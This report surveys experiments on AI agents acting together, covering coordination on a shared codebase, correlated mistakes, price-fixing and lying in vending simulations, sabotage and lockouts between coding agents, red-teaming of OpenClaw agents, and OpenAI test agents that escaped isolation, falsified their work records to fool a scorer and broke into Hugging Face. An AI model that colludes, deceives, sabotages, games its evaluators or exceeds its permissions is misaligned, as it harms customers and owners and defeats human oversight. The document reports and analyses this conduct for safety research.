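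### Building a game in 12 hours

Agents writing one program have to make their parts fit together, unlike agents looking for flaws, which can ignore one another's failures. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based, open-world fantasy game for a web browser. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. To add to the main version of the game, an agent opened a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that someone has to accept, or merge.

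The researchers measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged and how much code they shared. For each file, code sharing is the proportion that other agents wrote. Files to which an agent contributed more count for more in its average. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of the same length. Its score is:

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18

A score of 0 means the agent worked only on its own files, and a score near 1 means it mostly made small additions to other agents' files.

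In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. The agents changed the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned the work. The share they merged also fell steeply as the groups grew. One reason may be that a group of 10 agents contains 45 pairs whose changes could clash, while a group of 80 contains 3,160.

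Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they did so by hardly working together. The typical agent kept to its own files, where other agents' changes couldn't conflict with its own. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in this test, shared a fair amount of code and still merged most of its work.

Better coordination didn't produce a good game. All the games had baffling interfaces, were very hard to learn, and didn't run at a speed suited to people. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games. A high merged share shows only that the parts merged without conflicts, and is weak evidence that anybody would want to play the result.

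Some groups received a prompt that named the teams to form, such as programmers, artists and play-testers. Others received a prompt that made one agent chief executive and had the rest take assignments from it. Neither prompt made much difference. Cursor's agents had worked much better once they were split into planners and workers, but Cursor built a harness around its agents, whereas these groups only had roles described to them.

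### Why copies repeat one another's mistakes

In an early version of the game test, 30 agents started at the same time, and each named its own branch, a separate line of work on the code. Eighteen picked the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents could build anything impressive, over half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that compiles itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into the same problems separately.

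This happens because copies of a model have the same weights, so the same prompt in the same harness gives them the same probability for every possible next token. The software picks each token partly at random, which varies the wording but seldom leads an agent to an idea the model gives a low probability. These agents differ only in what they have read since they started, whereas people given the same instruction also differ in upbringing, job and habits.

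This weakens the usual case for asking several agents. Suppose each of five agents has a 20% chance of getting a decision wrong, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability:

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

If all five always make the same mistake, the figure stays at 20%, and the four extra agents have added nothing except confidence.

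Identical decisions can also do harm when each one would be sensible alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5. Anthropic had agents play such a game repeatedly and let them talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. An agent that defects in the hope of earning 5 gets only 1 if the other player is a copy that defects in the same round. Copies that always act alike can only earn 3 each or 1 each, so they would do better to cooperate.

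In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, they wrote background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second, which is a good way to get a free place if no other agent does the same. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500. At 30 requests a second, the agents' programs would need only about 22 hours of combined running time to make that many.

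Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. That should help, but different models also make similar mistakes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of this is chance, since two models guessing at random among three wrong answers will agree a third of the time.

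Agents can also copy a mistake from one another. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. While the agents were organising an event in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent this, because the agents all relied on the same file.

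### Detecting a source that lies

The AI Village agents believed a false report that they could have checked. Anthropic tested how well Claude models notice such reports. The model plays a listener that makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Its information comes from four scripted scouts that report on overlapping parts of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decisions, and nobody tells the listener that a source might be unreliable.

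The overlap lets the listener detect the lies. If one scout reports that the northern road is fast and two others report that it is slow, the listener has reason to doubt the first. If the same scout disagrees with the others again, the listener should stop relying on it.

The researchers compared each model with two simple rules. The first, naive trust, averages all the reports. The second, perfect detection, drops the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. A model's result is the share of the gap between these rules that it closes, as in Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. Newer models closed more of the gap. On the route decisions, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy even when the lies were frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

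### Pooling facts that only one member knows

The second trust test reverses the problem with a hidden profile, a task psychologists devised for groups of people. The facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and the facts that would correct it are divided among the members. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites research covering 65 studies, in which human groups discussed shared facts much more than unshared ones. They were also far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

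In Anthropic's version, four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then vote. The researchers ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often the better option got a majority. It did so about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups of other models did worse after discussing the evidence than if they had chosen at random, which would have been right 50% of the time.

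*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports a similar gap with 15 older models from other companies. On 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time.

One of their tasks shows why this is hard. Four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency. West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels. East Town has shelter and volunteers and is reached through a tunnel. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the footpaths to it. All four agents know these facts, which make North Hill look like the worst choice.

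Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth that a large fire is blocking the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is no use either, so people should go to North Hill by road. No single fact looks decisive, so an agent may see no reason to mention its own.

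The researchers then changed how the agents shared information, using 18 of the tasks.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of sharing facts and doubts, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

The last row shows that the agents could reach the right conclusion once they had the facts. They failed when they agreed on an answer before anyone had mentioned the dam. In the third row, each agent had to share one or two facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This small change in procedure is a realistic fix because nobody told the agents that their information differed.

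Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks. People also found hidden profiles hard. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts.

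### Why more suspicion would not fix both

An agent that ignored every report with only one source would not be misled by the lying scout, but it would also ignore the warning about the dam, which only one agent knows about. If it believed every report, it would take the dam seriously but follow the scout down the wrong road. Anthropic concludes that making the agent more trusting or more suspicious of all reports would improve one result at the expense of the other.

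An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23% to 49%, because the dissenter stopped the group from agreeing too soon. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on the same tasks fell from 89% to 31%.

However, an agent could pass both of Anthropic's tests by following a more careful rule, which is to distrust sources that others have contradicted but still accept reports that merely lack support. Other scouts contradict the liar's reports, while nobody contradicts the fact that only one member holds. Mythos 5 scored highest on both tests, so doing well on one doesn't require doing worse on the other.

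This rule would fail against a liar who chose lies nobody else could check. The agent would then have to judge the source by its record and what it stands to gain. Anthropic points out that people have institutions for this. Courts discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness, and a trader known for cheating loses business. Agents usually have neither a reputation to lose nor a court to appeal to.

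### Six agents and twenty researchers

Anthropic's tests used tidy tasks and mostly copies of one model. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary use for *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an e-mail account and access to a shared chat server. The agents could run any command and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them and tried to make them misbehave.

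Every agent had an owner, but most of the researchers who dealt with it were not its owner. One of these researchers asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and, when Ash inadvertently revealed that the secret existed, told Ash to delete the e-mail containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail. The researcher kept pressing, and Ash eventually proposed resetting its whole e-mail set-up, asked for confirmation and went ahead. Its owner had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. The sub-goal of deleting one e-mail was harmless, but Ash pursued it in a way that harmed its owner.

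Another researcher wrote to Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, and Mira praised their agreement as "good redundancy". But both had checked the story by asking the owner's chat account, one of those supposedly stolen. A real thief would have given the same reassuring answer. Both agents made the same mistake in their reasoning, and each took the other's agreement as further evidence.

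The agents could also teach one another skills in conversation, without anyone copying a file from a skill library. Doug had learned to download research papers and, when asked to, explained the method to Mira. The first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Mira reported what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested another address, which worked.

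Harmful instructions can spread the same way. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added instructions to it. Ash refused about half of them at first, but followed them after the researcher reworded them. It removed people from the server and tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

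Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. They let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against OpenClaw's security advice. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that would have let them work unprompted. The agents also resisted several attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake commands and role-play to get round its restrictions. In another case, Doug warned Mira that a researcher was probing their files, and Mira promised to stop complying. The researchers found no record of the promise in Mira's memory, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

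### Agents that answer to different owners

A single company ran all the agents in Anthropic's tests, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* belonged to members of one research project. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common rules. An organisation has fewer ways to prevent or repair a failure in each successive situation.

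If all the agents have the same owner, that owner can fix the queue by limiting each agent to one request a minute. If they have different owners, an owner who sets this limit loses places to those who don't. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales, where ninety turn back and the other ten catch all the fish. Someone with authority over the whole queue, or the whole harbour, has to set the limit and enforce it.

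The best remedy for hidden profiles is to require every agent to state all its facts at the start. This works well inside one company, but it is harder to use between two companies that are negotiating, because each has good reasons to keep some facts private. One partial answer is a cryptographic proof that lets an agent show, for example, that its owner can afford a purchase without revealing the bank balance. Reputation could help too, but only if agents keep a lasting identity, because otherwise an agent caught lying can come back under a new name.

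Even honest agents can misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent is ordering 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates for 3 July. Each agent follows its own company's conventions correctly, so neither detects an error.

Agents with different owners can still share a blind spot that neither owner can see, because two companies may use the same model without knowing it. Neither company has access to the other's prompts and logs, which makes it hard to test the agents together or to work out afterwards what went wrong. Once an agent has placed an order or sent data to another company, its owner can't reverse the action as it could on its own computers. The owner needs the other company's help or has to go to court, and both take much longer than the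 agents take to act.

Agents with different owners also have different goals. In other Anthropic experiments, Claude agents with competing goals fixed prices and sabotaged one another's work even when they had the same owner. Agreed rules and careful testing matter more when one agent may gain from another's mistake.

In mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents to anyone else's, according to Reid and colleagues. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people. A company can also end up dealing with an outside agent unintentionally, for example when it sets up an agent to answer customers and a customer sends an agent to ask the questions. The company doesn't control that agent and has never tested it.

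## Agents with competing goals: price-fixing and sabotage

AI agents that sell to the same customers have competing goals, but they all gain if prices stay high, so they can harm the public by fixing prices. Agents given incompatible jobs can also do harm by sabotaging each other. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs have seen both behaviors, mostly in Claude models.

### How sellers can hold a high price

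Economists study price competition with the Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product and each sets a price. Customers all buy from the cheapest seller, or split evenly among sellers tied for the lowest price.

Suppose every seller pays 10 for each unit, and customers will buy 100 units in total at any price up to 15. If all the sellers charge 15, they share a profit of 500. If one seller lowers its price to 14.99, it gets every customer and a profit of 499. But the others can undercut it in the same way, as long as the price is above 10. In a single round, competition therefore drives the price down to cost, even with only two sellers.

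Sellers who meet again and again can punish anyone who undercuts. Suppose each seller charges 15 as long as all the others do, and goes down to 10 for good once anybody charges less. Call the sellers' total profit per round Π and the number of sellers n. The value of next round's profit compared with this round's is δ, so if δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now. A seller who keeps to the high price earns:

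(Π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / [n(1 − δ)]

A seller who undercuts earns almost Π once and nothing after that. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if:

Π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ Π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

δ has to be at least 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 with three sellers and 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 with eight. Sellers in a larger group need to be more patient because each one's share is smaller, while the reward for undercutting stays the same. If δ is 0.8, a seller in a group of three earns about 833 by keeping to the high price and 500 by undercutting. In a group of eight, keeping to the high price earns only about 313, so the high price collapses.

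The argument holds only if the sellers don't know which round is the last. If they do, they will undercut one another in that round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. The formula shows only that a high price can last, since patient sellers could equally well charge 10 for ever. To get to 15, they have to settle on the same price and trust one another to keep to it, and talking helps them do both.

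### Agreed floors and matched prices

In results published in August 2026, Anthropic had three to eight agents play versions of this game. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

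Anthropic then removed every direct way for the agents to communicate. They could still see a public board with everyone's listings, and they used it to match one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices alone don't prove it. Competition also pushes sellers towards the same price, which is cost, and copies of one model might choose the same number without colluding. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price, which is the important fact here. The evidence about German petrol stations was better in this respect because it showed that margins had risen.

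Researchers could also make one agent cut its price and watch how the others respond. Agents that were competing would match the cut and keep the lower price. If the others instead priced far below the cut for a few rounds and then returned to the old price, they would be punishing the agent that made it, as in the derivation.

American and European competition law forbids agreements to fix prices, but a petrol station can usually match the price posted across the road without breaking the law. This rule works tolerably well for people, who find it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. Agents may find it much easier. They can check every listing each minute, so an agent that undercuts the others gains only a minute of extra sales before they respond.

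Customers pay the same inflated price whether or not the sellers exchanged messages, so it makes sense to call silent price matching collusion if the price stays above the competitive level because each agent expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. A court might still find no agreement to punish, and it would be unreasonable to ban sellers from looking at public prices.

### Vending-Bench Arena

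Andon Labs tests agents over much longer periods. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, bargains with them by e-mail, keeps the machine stocked and sets prices. Some suppliers are dishonest, and deliveries can arrive late. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

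In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can e-mail, trade with and pay one another, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In a round held in July 2026, the agents knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which model ran each machine, because the competitors had human names.

The instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. When Andon Labs tested Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published test results.

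Claude Opus 4.6 did very well, but it behaved badly. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the model got a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought from nobody else, when it had also ordered from the supplier's competitors. It also withheld refunds from customers and listed this among its successes at the end of the year. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its competitors into a price cartel.

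Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly. The three models' tactics included lying about refunds and using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

### What changed when Anthropic removed some training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a document of test results published with the model, partly attributes Opus 4.7's dishonesty to its training with business tasks and hostile agents, which Opus 4.8 did not receive. Andon Labs no longer found lying or attempts to gain power over competitors in Opus 4.8.

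However, price-fixing became less frequent but did not disappear. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether it was colluding, concluded that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened other agents with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices, the punishment that sustains a cartel in the repeated game. When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it seemed to do so because of the risk of being caught, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons.

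Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 had bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

The table compares four models, each running its business alone. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Futurism, the Opus 4.7 and 4.8 figures from Anthropic, and the Opus 5 figure from TechFeed. The last two columns also draw on the Arena.

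| Model | Final balance | Lying for profit | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | None found | Less often |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Yes |

The most honest model earned the least, but the missing training can't explain the whole gap. The figures for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from runs at maximum reasoning effort. At the next setting down, Opus 4.8 made $5,787 and Opus 4.7 made $7,971, a difference of 27% instead of 73%. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned so much at the maximum setting that it repeatedly filled its context window. The harness then had to compact the conversation more than twice as often, and the agent forgot more.

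Anthropic's explanation for the lying is plausible, because the company can see what went into the training. But successive models differ in many ways, so training the same model with and without the business tasks would be a stronger test.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* that removing the training probably explains why Opus 4.8 was also weaker against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent that never practises against dishonest opponents is likely to be easier to trick. Anthropic was working on training that would improve the model's business skills without making it dishonest.

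### The behaviour returns

The behavior returned within two weeks. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In an Arena with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

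In July, Opus 5 competed in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but it later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing products between the sellers.

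A broken truce is a bad sign for anyone who wants to make an honest agreement with the agent, though it is good for customers if the truce was about keeping prices high. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in that round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000, so breaking more agreements didn't win the game.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published the same month, calls the model the company's most aligned so far on an automated behavioural audit. Both findings can be true, because an audit that averages over many kinds of conversation may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has to beat other agents for money.

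Some of this may be role-play, since Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and people who bluff in a board game aren't necessarily dishonest at work. The instruction to do whatever it takes also encourages ruthless play. But a company could give a real purchasing agent a similar instruction, and an agent that wrongly believed it was in a simulation would cheat real people. The Arena is therefore good evidence of how these models behave under strong pressure to make money, but weaker evidence of how they ordinarily behave.

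### A market in which agents traded for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put much less pressure on its agents. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about things they might sell or buy. Every employee then got an agent with a $100 budget, and the agents posted offers and bargained in the company's chat system for a week. No human could step in or approve a deal once trading had started.

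The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Most deals seemed fair to the employees, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. One agent, however, bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another falsely claimed to have just moved house while arranging for somebody to spend a day with a dog. Unlike the lies in Vending-Bench, this one had no obvious use, and Anthropic suspects that the agent was imitating a person chatting online.

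Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences were about a fifth of the $12 median price. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

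People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Haiku at 4.06 and deals made by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If they had all chosen at random, 17 or more would have preferred Opus about 17% of the time.

Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices.

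This market was poorly suited to a cartel, because most of the goods were one-off items and the traders were colleagues. Its agents also had to satisfy a person's wishes, not just maximise a balance. The results suggest that agents can trade acceptably under those conditions. They also show that a market can be unfair without any lying or collusion, if some people can afford a better agent than others.

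### Three agents and three programming languages

Sellers can share the profit from a high price, but in another Anthropic experiment, inspired by something the company had seen in real use, only one agent could succeed. Three copies of the same model worked on one Python program, and each had to convert it to a different new language. The agents didn't know about one another at the start. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

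All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. An agent would install its version, find that another had replaced it, and put its own back. The agents then wrote programs that kept shutting down the other versions, disguised their own programs so that the others wouldn't remove them, and locked one another out of the shared machine. Control of that machine was an instrumental sub-goal, equally useful to all three agents even though their final goals were incompatible.

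The agents sometimes considered the harm to others. In one run, Mythos Preview thought about taking away the other agents' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

Any of the agents could have got a better result at any point by stopping to ask, since three different instructions for one program almost certainly meant that somebody had made a mistake. Anthropic thinks the older models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do. An agent that sees its rival as a colleague with different orders has a reason to send a message instead of looking for stronger defences, as it would against an enemy.

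The experiment gave the agents far more power over one another than a careful company would. With narrower permissions, they could still have overwritten one another's work, but they couldn't have locked one another out.

### Force, passivity and truce

Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds and also counted the runs that never settled. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way.

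Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the comparison, ended by force or didn't settle. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce.

In many successful runs, the agents wrote notes to one another explaining the conflicting orders, apologising and agreeing to stop. They removed their harmful programs and asked for a person to step in. After one such run, Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

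The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended, and the agents may have behaved very differently before that. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then gave the others their access back and made peace. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 118 truces began like this. An agent that has locked out its rivals can bargain from a much stronger position than one that offers a truce at the start.

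Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily cooperate better and can use force sooner. On a real system, a lockout of a few minutes could interrupt a service or cause data loss.

### Agents that settled it by tournament

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a tournament. Each would build the program in its own language, and they would keep the version that performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded gracefully and gave up their tasks.

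This was a much better way to end a fight than sabotage. No agent was locked out, the program had one working version, and all the agents followed a procedure they had accepted.

But the agents had no authority to make that decision. A company might want its program in Go because its staff know Go, even if the Rust version runs faster. The losing agents dropped their users' instructions because of a contest that no user had agreed to, judged on a measure chosen partly to suit one side. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the agents had gone from conflict to something close to collusion, because they were now cooperating in a way their users might not have wanted.

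An agent that never gave way would be no better, because three such agents would fight until somebody switched them off. The agents could instead stop work, leave the original program running and ask the users which language they wanted. That might delay the work by a few hours if nobody was available, but the people affected would make the choice. Some of the truces in Anthropic's experiment ended with a request for human help, but the 98% also includes truces in which the agents chose the winner themselves.

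## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside the test. Their goal was to pass a security exercise, and they reached the attack through a series of sub-goals, each of which made some sense as a way of achieving the one before.

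Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), reconstructs what the agents wrote to one another and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations study AI safety.

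### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 exercises. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of secret text that proves it got in. Developers run such tests before releasing a model to find out how much damage it could do. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. It launched tens of thousands of agents and let some work for days.

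Some of the exercises have no solution, because nobody can get the flag by using the specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the tasks. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of them, or 22%. The lower figure may mean that models had sometimes found a flag by another route. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was far more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

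(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

### From the exercise to the attack

1. The agents tried to get their flags by using the specified flaws. OpenAI had set this goal.
2. Agents with impossible tasks looked for help. On 8 July an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, noticed that it could leave messages in a shared system from which the agents installed software. It asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on this improvised board.
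3. The agents looked for a way to get flags without solving the exercises. Within hours they had worked out how the test generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task.
4. They tried to make this false solution look valid. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Some tried to swap their target program for an easier one, and many tried to falsify the records of their own actions.
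5. They tried to find out how the scorer worked, since a plan to fool it depended on knowing this.
6. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts data from similar tests, in the hope of finding clues. On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and the attack began in earnest the next day.

The last three steps were based on a mistake. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had on the first night, and the attack did not raise their score. In ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.7 also acted on a false theory of what the game required, but the only consequence was that it lost the game. The agents' mistake is little reassurance, because they would have had a better reason to attack if the scorer had been stricter.

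The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

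### What the attackers were looking for

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat by looking up solutions. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, disagree. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they say the agents already had the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to trick the scorer.

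The investigators had an AI model categorize the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack. These agents all joined during the hour when the most new agents did, and each could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
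| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents sought both the scorer and the solutions, so the two accounts are closer than they first seem. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified about 60 agents as seeking the scorer and about 30 as seeking solutions or records. Two thirds also sought access or login details more generally, which are standard examples of instrumental sub-goals. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. They add that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and were just looking for something interesting.

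### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could run for much longer. PHASEONE10841 sent the new agent its notes and let it take over the research. The new agent reasoned that it should delegate work instead of doing everything itself, and became the board's main coordinator.

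The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Sub-agents work for an orchestrator in much the same way, except that here no person had put the coordinator in charge.

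The coordinator did not control everything. PHASEONE10841 had started the search for Hugging Face logins, and other agents led the attack once it was under way. The coordinator sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. After they found none, it seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

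The agents sent about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files in less than a week, or nearly 60 items each on average. They also developed better ways of communicating. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first, and this time other agents adopted the practice. The two agents were copies of the same model and came up with the idea separately, as Anthropic's agents did when 18 of them chose the same name for their work.

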